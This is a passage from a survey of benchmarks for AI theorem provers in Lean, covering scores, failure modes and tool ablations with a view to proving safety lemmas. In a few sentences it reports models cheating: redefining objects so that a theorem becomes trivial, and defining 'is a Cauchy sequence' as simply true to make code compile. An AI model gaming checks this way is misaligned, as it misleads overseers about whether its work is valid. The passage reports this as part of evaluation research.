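FormalML's problems are mostly single steps. *RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) tested provers on 613 whole theorems from six research projects in Lean. The best prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved an average of 8.8% of the theorems per project with 128 attempts, or 10.3% when it was also given the informal proof.

Poiroux and colleagues ran the test in two modes. In the harder mode, the prover could use only the project's main theorems. In the easier one, it could also use the technical lemmas people had written during the project. On a project about information and probability theory, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 13 of 124 theorems in the harder mode and 27 in the easier one. The prover and theorems were the same in both modes, so this supports Arnal and colleagues' claim that missing supporting theory is a major obstacle. It isn't the only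 obstacle, though, because on a project in analysis, where the human proofs average 27 lines, the same prover proved three of 110 theorems without the technical lemmas and two with them.

The absolute scores are probably too low, because most of the models could write at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. That limit leaves no room for long reasoning and would cut off many long proofs. The human proofs average nearly 17 lines, and the longest has 248.

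The comparison between Llemma and the first Goedel-Prover still holds, because both were tested under the same limit. Llemma, a 2023 model, was trained on mathematical text but not specifically on finding proofs. With the technical lemmas available, it averaged 9.5%, while Goedel-Prover averaged 7.0%. Poiroux and colleagues note that provers trained on self-contained statements may be worse at using a long file of earlier results. This is some of the better evidence that specialized training can make a model worse at other kinds of proof tasks, although it concerns an early prover and a gap of 2.5 points.

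*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, produced even lower scores. Its 200 theorems cover mathematical analysis, including measure theory, which the noisy vehicle's proof relies on. With 32 attempts, the 7-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter provers solved 5% or 6% of the undergraduate theorems and none of those from PhD exams. With eight attempts at the undergraduate theorems, the general model GPT-5.5 solved 16%, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 5.05%, and Qwen3.5, an open general model with 397 billion parameters, solved 3.14%. Goedel-Prover's specialized training therefore still made up for its much smaller size compared with Qwen3.5.

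Differences between Mathlib versions may have lowered these scores. Pu and colleagues ran the test with a 2026 version and found that one of the two main causes of failure was the use of Mathlib facts that don't exist. Some of those names may have been correct in the older versions the provers were trained on. But a version mismatch can't explain the gap between undergraduate and PhD theorems, or the results where one prover was run on the same test in two ways.

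*Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, tested a skill closer to finding a certificate. Its benchmark, AMBER, covers optimization and high-dimensional probability, among other subjects. Many of the problems require the model to construct an object and then prove that it works. For example, it must find that ½xᵀAx − bᵀx is minimized at A⁻¹b and then prove it. General models consistently beat specialized provers. According to the paper, this is because training on proofs made the provers worse at following complex instructions, though model size could again explain some of the difference.

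### How far the rankings disagree

Five of the small provers took at least two of these tests:

| Prover | FormalML, 32 attempts | RLMEval, 128 attempts | Lean4Physics, 16 attempts | MA-ProofBench undergraduate, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 62.1% (39.5% with long reasoning) | 8.8% | 14.5% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 59.3% | 6.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 49.3% | Not tested | 13.0% | 5% |
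| Kimina-Prover, 7B or 8B | 45.7% | 3.2% | 12.5% | Not tested |
| Goedel-Prover, first version | 45.1% | 4.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

The RLMEval scores are for the harder mode without informal proofs, and the Lean4Physics scores are for runs with PhysLib. The provers rank in nearly the same order in every column if we use DeepSeek-Prover-V2's FormalML score without long reasoning. The last two columns add little evidence about the ranking, because the scores differ by four problems out of 200 in the first of them and one out of 100 in the second.

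The provers rank differently on competition problems. On the 45 miniF2F problems that Ospanov and colleagues considered too simple, a version of Goedel-Prover-V2 originally scored about twice as high as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, but on FormalML the older DeepSeek model leads by 10 points. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solves 75.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, according to Poiroux and colleagues, but in its reasoning mode it comes last on FormalML.

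Yang and colleagues suspect that some provers have overfitted to competition problems. But most of the provers that do worse than expected on FormalML reason at length, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 moves from last place to second, just behind STP, when it doesn't. Its knowledge of Lean is the same in both modes, so much of the disagreement between contest and FormalML results may come from long reasoning, which helps on contest problems but wastes attempts on routine ones. With a single attempt each, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Goedel-Prover-V2 are almost level on FormalML, at 21.4% and 20.2%.

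That explanation is less worrying than overfitting, because a user can switch off long reasoning or change the number of attempts. But it still makes miniF2F rankings a poor guide to choosing a small prover for routine safety lemmas.

### What has replaced these provers

The small provers in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Leang and colleagues released newer ones in June 2026. Much of the recent effort has gone into agents. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes several, including Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives the coding agent Claude Code a set of Lean tools, and Hilbert and Aristotle, which split a goal into parts and prove each part separately.

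The older models are now used mainly as baselines. In August 2026, *MechGeo* (2026), a paper on Euclidean geometry, still tested Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, with 32 separate attempts at each statement and no feedback between them. It also ran Numina-Lean-Agent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with up to five rounds of interaction and two hours per problem. If a proof failed to compile because `linarith` doesn't work on vectors, an agent like that could try something else.

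## Frontier models tested on applied and graduate mathematics

Frontier models improved so much during 2026 that the month of a test matters nearly as much as its subject. In March, the best of them proved a third of the problems in a graduate-level set. By the end of October, four systems had perfect scores on a later version of that set.

### Graduate problems in March 2026

Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *FormalProofBench*, tested 13 general models on 200 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams. Of these, 56 are about real analysis and 34 about probability and random processes, which PutnamBench barely covers. Each model worked as an agent for up to 40 turns. It could search Mathlib with Loogle and run Lean code to see errors, and had to submit a proof before the turns ran out.

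The formalizers chose only problems that people could state and prove with the Mathlib of the time, so missing theory is a poor explanation for the failures. Some problems did, however, depend on a theorem that had only recently been added to Mathlib.

One sample problem comes from Dembo's lecture notes on probability. Let μ assign a real number to every measurable set, and suppose that two things hold:

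- μ(A ∪ B) = μ(A) + μ(B) whenever A and B are disjoint and measurable.
- μ(Bₙ) → 0 whenever B₁ ⊇ B₂ ⊇ … are measurable sets with no point common to all of them.

The prover must show that μ(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) = μ(A₁) + μ(A₂) + … for any sequence of disjoint measurable sets. To see why this is true, let Bₙ be the union of all the sets after Aₙ. The first rule gives

μ(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) = μ(A₁) + … + μ(Aₙ) + μ(Bₙ),

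and the last term goes to 0 by the second rule.

A textbook proof could stop there, but Lean defines an infinite sum as zero unless the series converges in every order. In the English version of the problem, μ is never negative, so the series does converge in every order. The Lean hypotheses printed in the paper omit that condition, so the prover has to allow for negative values. It can apply the same argument to just the sets with μ(Aₙ) > 0 to show that the positive terms have a finite sum, then do the same for the negative terms. The formal problem is still true, but slightly harder than the English one.

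Safety proofs rely on this kind of result. If the probability of a collision within T steps is at most δ for every T, an engineer needs countable additivity to conclude that the probability of *ever* colliding is at most δ.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5% and GPT-5 with 17%. Opus 4.5 took more than an hour per problem on average and cost $1.34.

Ravi and colleagues describe a common failure in which a model decided that it needed a certain lemma, searched for it, found nothing, and kept searching under other names until it had wasted most of its turns. The lemma often didn't exist. Stronger models tended to write and run code early and to search only when they reached a gap. The noisy vehicle's proof could easily lead to this failure, since searching for its maximal inequality by name turns up the wrong lemma. Running more code was only modestly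 correlated with success, though. GPT-5 did fairly well with very few runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and solved 4%.

### Unfinished proofs from working projects

Textbook exercises are still tidier than the proof obligations that arise within a project. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collects such obligations from `sorry` placeholders in 78 active Lean projects on GitHub, and had 5,663 usable cases by January 2026. The test used 1,000 recent cases, of which 562 came from projects that formalize particular theorems, 216 from teaching material, and the rest from libraries, software tools and benchmarks.

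The prover has to fill one gap, using whatever definitions and lemmas the project has. The proofs were unfinished in these projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen a solution in training.

| Approach | 1 attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of Lean tactics | 8.4% | Not applicable |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% |
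| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 13.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 1.8% | 7.7% |

The models in this table work without feedback. Letson and colleagues also ran versions that received Lean's error messages and revised their proofs for up to 16 rounds. An agent built on Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, and the researchers concluded that feedback mattered more than any other factor they varied.

As on FormalML, ordinary tactics did surprisingly well. The fixed list of tactics beat a single attempt by Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 and solved some tasks that the best agent missed. A safety project should run such tactics first, since they take almost no compute.

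The low percentages are less informative than the comparisons between approaches, because nobody knows how many of the gaps can be filled. Some are student exercises and some are open research problems, and a project's author may have written a false statement without noticing. Kimina-Prover was also at a disadvantage, since small provers usually learn to complete whole theorems, not one step inside a proof.

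### Applied mathematics in May

Safety certificates use a lot of optimization and matrix algebra. For example, xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function for the linear system x(t + 1) = Ax(t) if P and P − AᵀPA are positive definite. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this kind of material, using 1,000 proof obligations from 778 textbook exercises in optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. They include modelling problems and proofs that algorithms converge.

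An exercise in an applied textbook often can't be understood without the surrounding text. It may refer to "the algorithm above" or assume that every matrix in the chapter is symmetric. Long and colleagues built software that follows each reference back through the book, adds the missing definitions and conditions, and translates the result into Lean piece by piece. In the first review, 26.5% of the exercises passed, and repairs raised the usable share to 54.3%.

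Those figures come from reviews by a language model. Ospanov and colleagues found that a model accepted 97% of miniF2F translations, while Lean experts accepted only about 66%. Long and colleagues compared each statement with its source in much more detail, but some of the final obligations are probably still wrong, and a few may be impossible to prove.

The models were much better at the mathematics than at formalizing it. They solved between 70% and 84% of the problems in one attempt when answering in ordinary mathematical language. With 32 attempts in Lean, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 19.67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19.28% and GPT-5.4 solved 11.7%. Some of this gap may reflect more lenient grading, since a written proof can omit a side condition and still look correct, but a fourfold difference is too large for that to be the main reason.

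GPT-5.4 then solved 44% of the problems when run again as an agent with Lean's error messages and search tools. It used about 2 million tokens per problem, several times as many as any model had used for its 32 separate attempts. Because the model and the problems stayed the same, the result is good evidence that much of the earlier failure came from how the model was used.

Two systems built for long Lean projects did even better. On a random sample of 200 exercises, with eight hours per exercise, M2F solved 71.5% and Harmonic's Aristotle solved 62.5%. Zaiwen Wen worked on both M2F and CAM-Bench, but this probably didn't affect the result because the check was automatic.

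Long and colleagues also classified the failures. One failure can involve several problems, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Share of failures involving | Models with 32 attempts | M2F (57 failures) | Aristotle (75 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library use: invented or misused lemmas, missing theory | 72.6% | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| Types: wrong dimensions, number types or side conditions | 50.8% | 45.6% | 38.7% |
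| Long-proof control: unfinished lemmas, abandoned plans | 71.5% | 68.4% | 69.3% |

Library errors make up a smaller share of the agents' failures, probably because an agent that invents a lemma name gets an error message and can look for the real one. Trouble with long proofs still accounts for around 70% of failures, but the agents may still have improved at long proofs. M2F failed only 57 times, so this trouble affected 39 of its 200 problems, or about a fifth. Most of the failures that remained in May were of a kind that a proof with many linking lemmas would be likely to cause.

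### Perfect scores in October

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) continues the work of FormalProofBench, whose lead author works at the company. The current version has 100 private problems, the same tools and the same limit of 40 turns. The results of 29 October include these:

| System | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 26% | $0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77% | $1.37 |
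| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | $1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 |
| Aleph Prover | 100% | $9.35 |

Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from earlier versions, so the rise from 33.5% in March to 100% in October doesn't measure progress. The first row is a better baseline because it compares models on the same problems. A leading model from February solved about a quarter of them, and three general models now solve them all, typically in under ten minutes.

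One of the public examples asks for a bounded continuous function on the positive numbers that tends to 0 but is not in Lᵖ for any p > 0, meaning that the integral of |f|ᵖ is infinite for every such p. The solution uses f(x) = 1/log(x + 2). Logarithms grow more slowly than any power of x, so for each p there is a constant C with (log(x + 2))ᵖ ≤ Cx for all x ≥ 2. So f(x)ᵖ ≥ 1/(Cx), and the integral of 1/x diverges. The Lean version takes about 65 lines, most of them about exponents and integrability. The prover had to invent a function and then prove the side conditions, as it would for the noisy vehicle.

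Many of the weaker models failed mainly because they didn't submit proofs, and Vals AI counts only submitted ones. Nearly all of DeepSeek V4's submissions were correct, but it submitted so few that it scored 16%. Other models still got stuck in the long searches that Ravi and colleagues had described. The leading models used fewer tool calls than most. They looked for a specific lemma, checked it in Lean and submitted a proof.

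ProofBench accepts `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a goal by running compiled code, so proofs that use it depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Accepting it affected only two problems and seven models, but the rule would need to change for safety work, because an engineer who wants to trust as little software as possible would forbid the tactic.

A perfect score on problems that include measure theory and random processes is much better evidence for the vehicle lemma than a perfect Putnam score. The lemma's proof uses standard theory, nearly all of it in Mathlib, and the leading models should be able to write it for a few dollars. ProofBench is much weaker evidence about safety lemmas whose supporting theory is missing from Mathlib. At least one of its problems is of this kind, and concerns the dimension of intersections in algebraic geometry. Aristotle wrote about 450 lines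 of supporting theory to prove it, and Aleph's proof cost $113, twelve times Aleph's average.

### Theorems that need new theory

For AutoformBench, Arnal and colleagues chose theorems just beyond what Mathlib covers, so that an agent would have to build something missing from Mathlib before it could prove them. Mathematicians with at least a PhD wrote the formal statements, and a second expert and the team checked them. Most of the 341 tasks have one gap to fill, but 111 have several, and an agent gets credit for a task only if it fills every gap.

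The checking caught at least one error in a source. A textbook on submodular functions, a class of functions on sets, gives the minimum of such a function F as F(V) − min‖s‖₁, where V is the whole set and s ranges over certain vectors. Suppose that V has one element, F(∅) = 0 and F(V) = −1. The minimum of F is −1, but the only permitted vector is s = −1, so the printed formula gives −1 − 1 = −2. The correct formula is ½(F(V) − min‖s‖₁), which gives −1. If the experts had copied the printed formula, every agent would have failed because the statement was false. Papers on safety certificates presumably contain similar misprints.

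GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, or 82%. Claude Opus 5 solved 211 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 201. Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, just over three months before Astra, solved 150, the fewest of the nine models. The models ran at different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, since Opus 5 still solved 204 at the setting Opus 4.8 used.

These tasks cost far more than those on ProofBench. The nine models' 3,069 runs cost about $125,600, or $41 each, and 62% of that was spent on failed runs. Few failed runs reached the $200 limit, and Opus 4.8 gave up in all 191 of its failures. When an agent gave up before spending a tenth of its budget, the software told it to continue. After being told to continue, Astra proved 12 of the 13 theorems it had tried to abandon, so a safety team that stops when an agent first gives up may be stopping too early.

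The agents' reports of success were nearly always right, and only 10 of 2,969 final reports claimed a proof that the grader rejected. Arnal and colleagues found that many frontier models tend to cheat, for example by redefining an object to make the theorem trivial. Their grader therefore copies only the agent's proof files into a clean project and checks that the original statements and definitions are unchanged.

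### A shared order of difficulty

Mostly the same tasks were hard for all nine models. Every model solved the same 129 tasks, and none solved another 59. In a typical pair, the stronger model solved all but two of the tasks that the weaker one solved. Astra missed only one task that any other model solved.

On SorryDB, by contrast, each approach solved tasks that the others missed. This may be partly because a single unaided attempt depends a lot on luck, whereas an agent can keep working until it reaches the limit of its ability. When Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three times on a panel of 72 tasks, each got the same result all three times on 69 of them. If a strong agent like these can't prove a safety lemma, another attempt or a weaker agent from a different company probably won't help much.

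Arnal and colleagues attribute a task's difficulty to the amount of supporting theory that the agent must construct. In Astra's 281 accepted proofs, they counted only the proof of each target theorem and the code it depended on, directly or indirectly, which excluded abandoned attempts. The proofs of the targets made up 6% of this code, and definitions and lemmas that Astra had added made up the other 94%. The median proof had 300 lines, with 20 new lemmas and 3 new definitions, and the longest had 2,640 lines. Fewer models tended to solve the tasks for which Astra's proofs were longer (rank correlation −0.84).

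The 94% figure is weaker evidence for their explanation than it looks. Any long proof is easier to write as a series of lemmas, even if the library lacks nothing. Aleph's Putnam proofs also contain many lemmas, although the problems need no new theory. The correlation has the same weakness, since a proof can be long simply because the argument is long. A better sign of missing theory is that 73% of Astra's proofs introduced new definitions, which splitting a proof into steps for convenience usually doesn't require.

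### The sources nearest to safety lemmas

Arnal and colleagues published separate scores for each of the 24 sources. None is a textbook on control theory or Markov processes, but five cover the mathematics behind many safety lemmas. The table compares them with the source on elliptic curves, which is about number theory:

| Source | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
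|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Differential analysis | 18 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Partial differential equations | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Probability | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Matrix concentration | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These five together | 58 | 57 | 51 | 48 | 41 |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| All 24 sources | 341 | 281 | 211 | 201 | 150 |

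Astra solved 98% of the tasks from the five sources and 41% of those on elliptic curves. Opus 4.8 solved 71% of the tasks from the five sources and 44% of the whole benchmark. Only one of Astra's 60 failures was on a task from these sources, compared with about ten if the failures had been spread at random over the 341 tasks.

This evidence is limited, partly because high-dimensional statistics supplies 25 of the 58 tasks and was easy for every model. Without those tasks, Astra still solved 32 of 33, but Opus 4.8's success rate falls to 61% (20 of 33). The samples from probability and matrix concentration are also very small. The choice of five sources was a matter of judgement, but a broader choice gives much the same result. Astra solved all 40 tasks added by including the sources on complex analysis, submodular functions, sparsity and low-rank models.

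A more serious problem is that the tasks aren't equally hard. Arnal and colleagues looked for challenging proofs within each source, but an introductory course on differential equations has easier theorems than an advanced one on number theory. They also avoided theorems so far from Mathlib that an agent would have had no chance of proving them. The scores therefore show how well models do on analysis and probability where Mathlib already covers the groundwork, and can't be extended to subjects where it covers very little.

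Matrix concentration shows how quickly a familiar subject can become difficult. Suppose that S is the sum of independent random numbers X₁, …, Xₙ. A standard way to bound the chance that S is large is to choose some θ > 0 and use

P(S ≥ t) ≤ e^(−θt) · E[e^(θS)] = e^(−θt) · E[e^(θX₁)] · … · E[e^(θXₙ)].

The last step works because e^(a+b) = eᵃeᵇ and the variables are independent. If the Xᵢ are random matrices, the identity generally fails, because matrices needn't commute. A common proof instead uses Lieb's theorem, a deep result about matrix exponentials. Engineers sometimes need such bounds when they estimate a system with many state variables from noisy data. Eight of the nine models solved none of these three tasks. One of the eight was Opus 5, which had solved every task in probability and high-dimensional statistics.

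Theorems about random quantities and differential equations were easier for the agents than theorems about elliptic curves, which is hardly what sceptics of AI safety proofs would predict. This fits fairly well with the explanation that agents do better where the library has more supporting theory, since Mathlib has a good deal of analysis and probability. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the applied sources had easier theorems. Separating the two would require comparing tasks whose informal proofs are equally hard but which differ in how much supporting theory the library has.

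The models rank in nearly the same order on the five sources as on the whole benchmark, and no model has a particular strength in applied mathematics. This is presumably what Arnal and colleagues mean when they give the mathematical domain less weight, as they can't mean that all subjects are equally hard.

### Theorems about motion on the lean-eval leaderboard

Most of these tasks are about fixed objects, such as an inequality, an estimator or a space of functions, while a safety lemma is about how something changes over time. The best evidence on theorems of that kind comes from lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. Its theorems are hard but usually have known proofs, and their statements mostly use existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additions. Anyone may submit a proof, which Comparator then checks.

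Logical Intelligence reports that, on an early set of 55 problems, its own Aleph Prover solved 27, ByteDance's Seed Prover 26 and Aristotle 24. Seed Prover led an earlier version of lean-eval with 45 problems solved, and Axiom Math's Axiom Prover now leads with 264. The benchmark has grown, so comparing these totals overstates the pace of progress, but the latest theorems are not easy. They include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had proved only recently.

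Several of Axiom Prover's theorems concern motion. One is the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which says that for differential equations in two variables, a path that stays in a bounded region either keeps returning arbitrarily close to a resting point or approaches a repeating cycle. An engineer could use this to prove that a simple circuit must oscillate. Another theorem shows that certain regular motions persist when the system is slightly disturbed, and a third is about bodies that move under gravity and fly apart.

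These are general theorems that people have to prove only once, and they are considerably deeper than anything the pendulum's certificate needs. Their proofs make it hard to argue that all theorems about physical systems are beyond AI. They are weaker evidence that AI can prove linking lemmas, which are shallow but numerous and depend on one project's definitions.

Lean-eval is also a contest in which entrants choose their own tools, set their own budgets and submit only their successes. Axiom Prover's lead could therefore come from its training, its tools or its budget, and the ranking can't separate their effects. The maintainers dropped many problems that Aristotle could solve in a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage. They also give no credit for readable or reusable code.

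## Experiments that change the definitions, the tools or the training

Separating the effects of a prover's training, tools and budget requires changing one and keeping the others the same, as several groups did in 2026. Two groups instead kept the prover the same and changed the wording or definitions of a problem.

### One exercise, two sets of definitions

A prover that works well only with Mathlib's definitions would be of limited use to a safety project, which needs its own definitions. *TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much provers depend on Mathlib's definitions, using 150 exercises from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. Tao's Lean version of the book builds numbers, sets and limits largely from scratch. GPT-5.1 drafted an equivalent statement of each exercise with Mathlib's definitions, and human experts found and corrected 33 faulty drafts.

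Small provers made 128 attempts at each statement and general models made eight, all without feedback from Lean. The prompts for the textbook versions included the definitions.

| Model | Attempts | Mathlib's definitions | Textbook's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 70.7% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% |
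| The same, without long reasoning | 128 | 54.7% | 38.0% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% |

The small provers' average score fell from 63.5% to 37.6%. The paper gives this fall as roughly 26%, meaning percentage points, and the relative fall is about 41%.

One of the exercises is backwards induction. If P(k + 1) implies P(k) for every k, and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m up to n. With simplified names, the two versions look almost the same:

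```lean
-- Mathlib's natural numbers
theorem backwards (P : ℕ → Prop) (n : ℕ) (start : P n)
    (step : ∀ k, P (k + 1) → P k) : ∀ m ≤ n, P m

-- the textbook's own natural numbers
theorem backwards (P : Chapter2.Nat → Prop) (n : Chapter2.Nat)
    (start : P n) (step : ∀ k, P (k++) → P k) : ∀ m ≤ n, P m
```

In the textbook version, a natural number is either zero or the successor k++ of another natural number. Addition works by recursion on the left number, so 0 + m is m, and (k++) + m is (k + m)++. The statement m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a.

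To prove the theorem from these definitions, one can show by induction on a that P(m + a) implies P(m). The case a = 0 needs m + 0 = m, and the case a++ needs m + (a++) = (m + a)++. In the second case, the hypothesis `step` then gives P(m + a) from P((m + a)++), and the induction hypothesis gives P(m). The definition provides both facts about addition only with the two numbers swapped, so each needs its own induction on m. Mathlib already has them, along with tactics that apply them automatically. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and the textbook version in none.

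The two versions differ in more than vocabulary, because Taylor and colleagues put into the prompt only what the statement needs to compile, which leaves out most of the lemmas that the book proves. An engineer would normally let the prover use such lemmas. In Li's renaming experiment, the prompt did include the earlier theorems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lost no significant accuracy. A good part of the 26 points is therefore probably due to the missing lemmas.

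The loss grows quickly with the number of new definitions. On the 35 exercises that need none, the models averaged 67% on the textbook versions and 68% on the Mathlib versions. On the 34 that need ten or more, they averaged 6% on the textbook versions and 53% on the Mathlib versions. Because the Mathlib scores fell much less, harder mathematics alone can't explain the drop on the textbook versions.

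The loss also depends heavily on the chapter. Set theory accounts for 64 of the 150 exercises and about five-sixths of the small provers' total loss. In the chapters on continuous functions, derivatives and integrals, the small provers solved 42% of the textbook versions and 43% of the Mathlib versions. This is encouraging for safety lemmas about motion, which depend much more on calculus than on a new theory of sets.

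An exercise about limits may help to explain the near tie. If f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ h(x), and f and h both tend to L, then so does g. Tao's version uses Mathlib's real numbers and spells out what a limit is: for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of the given point. The prover takes the smaller of the δ's for f and h, and then

L − ε < f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ h(x) < L + ε.

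Mathlib expresses limits through filters, which are more abstract, and the prover has to translate the inequalities before it can use them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved the textbook version in 2 of 128 attempts and the Mathlib version in none. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a concrete definition that uses familiar numbers apparently does little harm.

General models lost less than most of the small provers when the definitions changed. GPT-5.1 solved 51 of 64 set theory exercises with Mathlib's definitions and 41 with the textbook's. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 52 to 25, although it had 16 times as many attempts. Lean4Physics found the same pattern when it gave models an unfamiliar physics library. Some small provers hardly use new definitions. When Taylor and colleagues removed the definitions from the prompt, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 74 solved exercises to 46,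 but Kimina-Prover fell only from 33 to 30.

In a real project, somebody also has to write the definitions, and models can do this badly. While preparing the exercises, the team found that a model told only to make the code compile might define "is a Cauchy sequence" as simply true, which makes any theorem with that conclusion trivial. A model could define "is a safe state" the same way. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of a proof that an agent formalized mostly by itself, found that the agent had the most trouble with definitions. One duplicated a definition that Mathlib already had under another name. The agent's proofs were much cleaner where they used only Mathlib's objects. The review covers a single project in abstract geometry, so it is weak evidence about how often an agent would mishandle the definitions in a vehicle model.

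### Knowing the theorem and proving it

A prover can fail because it doesn't know which theorem to use, or because it can't turn a good idea into Lean code. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *MathAdv*. Their benchmark, released in August, has 321 undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 fields, and 298 of the problems have Lean statements. For most problems, they also wrote a multiple-choice question about which theorem or method to use. For 81 problems, they wrote a version that asks only for the answer, and for 30 they wrote a restatement that needs the same mathematics.

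One of the probability problems is close to a safety lemma. A random walk S starts at 0 and moves up by 1 with probability p and down by 1 otherwise, where p isn't 1/2. It stops at time τ, when it first reaches a lower limit a or an upper limit b. The problem is to find the average value of τ. The multiple-choice answer is the optional stopping theorem, which the noisy vehicle's proof also uses.

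Let r = (1 − p)/p. The expected values of r^S(n) and S(n) − (2p − 1)n stay constant as n grows. Applying the theorem to the power of r gives

P(the walk stops at b) = (rᵃ − 1)/(rᵃ − rᵇ),

and applying it to the other process gives

(2p − 1) · E[τ] = a · P(the walk stops at a) + b · P(the walk stops at b).

Dividing by 2p − 1 gives the answer. A Lean proof needs more steps because τ has no upper bound. The prover can apply the theorem at the smaller of τ and n, let n go to infinity, and show that the expected values converge.

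Here is how several models did when they worked without an agent's tools:

| Model | Chose the right theorem | Gave the right answer | Proved it in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 64.2% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 58.0% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with tree search | 38.7% | 42.0% | 16.6% |
| Goedel-Prover, first version | 21.2% | 4.9% | 10.6% |
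| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Not reported | Not reported | 21.9% |

The columns cover different sets of problems, and nearly a third of the answer-only questions are about calculus, so the differences between columns are rough. The Lean percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 320, although only 298 have Lean statements. If the other 22 were counted as failures, Goedel-Prover-V2's 70 proofs would be 23.5% of the problems it could have solved.

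Even so, GPT-5.4 usually identified the right theorem to use but rarely produced a valid proof. The first Goedel-Prover proved as many theorems as GPT-5.4, yet its multiple-choice score was about what random guessing would give if every question had five options, as the published example does. Its training on Lean proofs may simply have left it unable to answer ordinary questions.

Yuan and colleagues then put the right multiple-choice answer into the prompt as a hint. The hint helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, but made two variants of the first Goedel-Prover substantially worse. An engineer who knows that a safety lemma follows from optional stopping should probably include that fact in the prompt for a general model, but not for a small, older prover.

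The results on the restated problems are harder to interpret. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six originals whose restatements it failed, and no restatement whose original it failed. For most of the other provers, the counts were around four and two, a difference that chance could easily produce. The restatements may also require extra work. In one original, the prover must show that all weighted averages of three given points form a certain triangle, while in the restatement it must show that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. To prove the restatement, it has to connect convex sets with weighted averages or find a different argument. More than half of the 30 pairs are about probability, so a larger version of this test would be useful for safety work.

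### Taking tools away

GPT-5.4's result on MathAdv suggests that the main difficulty is writing valid Lean, which Lean itself can help a model do. Arnal and colleagues tested how much this help matters on the 230 AutoformBench tasks with a single gap. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the formal files and the textbook proof in one request, with no tools and no chance to revise. It solved 6 tasks this way and 163 when working as an agent. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 3 with a single request and 148 as an agent.

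An agent's run also involves far more computation than a single answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate feedback. A more careful experiment kept the agent's loop and its $200 budget but removed individual tools, on a fixed panel of 72 tasks:

| Tools removed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| Scratchpad for running pieces of Lean | 45 | 36 |
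| Mathlib search | 44 | 35 |
| Compiling the whole project | 39 | 24 |
| Scratchpad and compiling | 4 | 1 |
| Everything except reading and editing files | 1 | 1 |

Each model could do without the scratchpad, and Sol could nearly do without compiling the project, because one tool partly replaces the other. On 26 tasks where Sol couldn't compile the project directly, it ran the same command through the scratchpad. Without either tool, both models failed almost everywhere, even though they had the same budget and a working search engine. This is the strongest evidence from any of these experiments that a single factor matters, and it comes from recent models on hard theorems.

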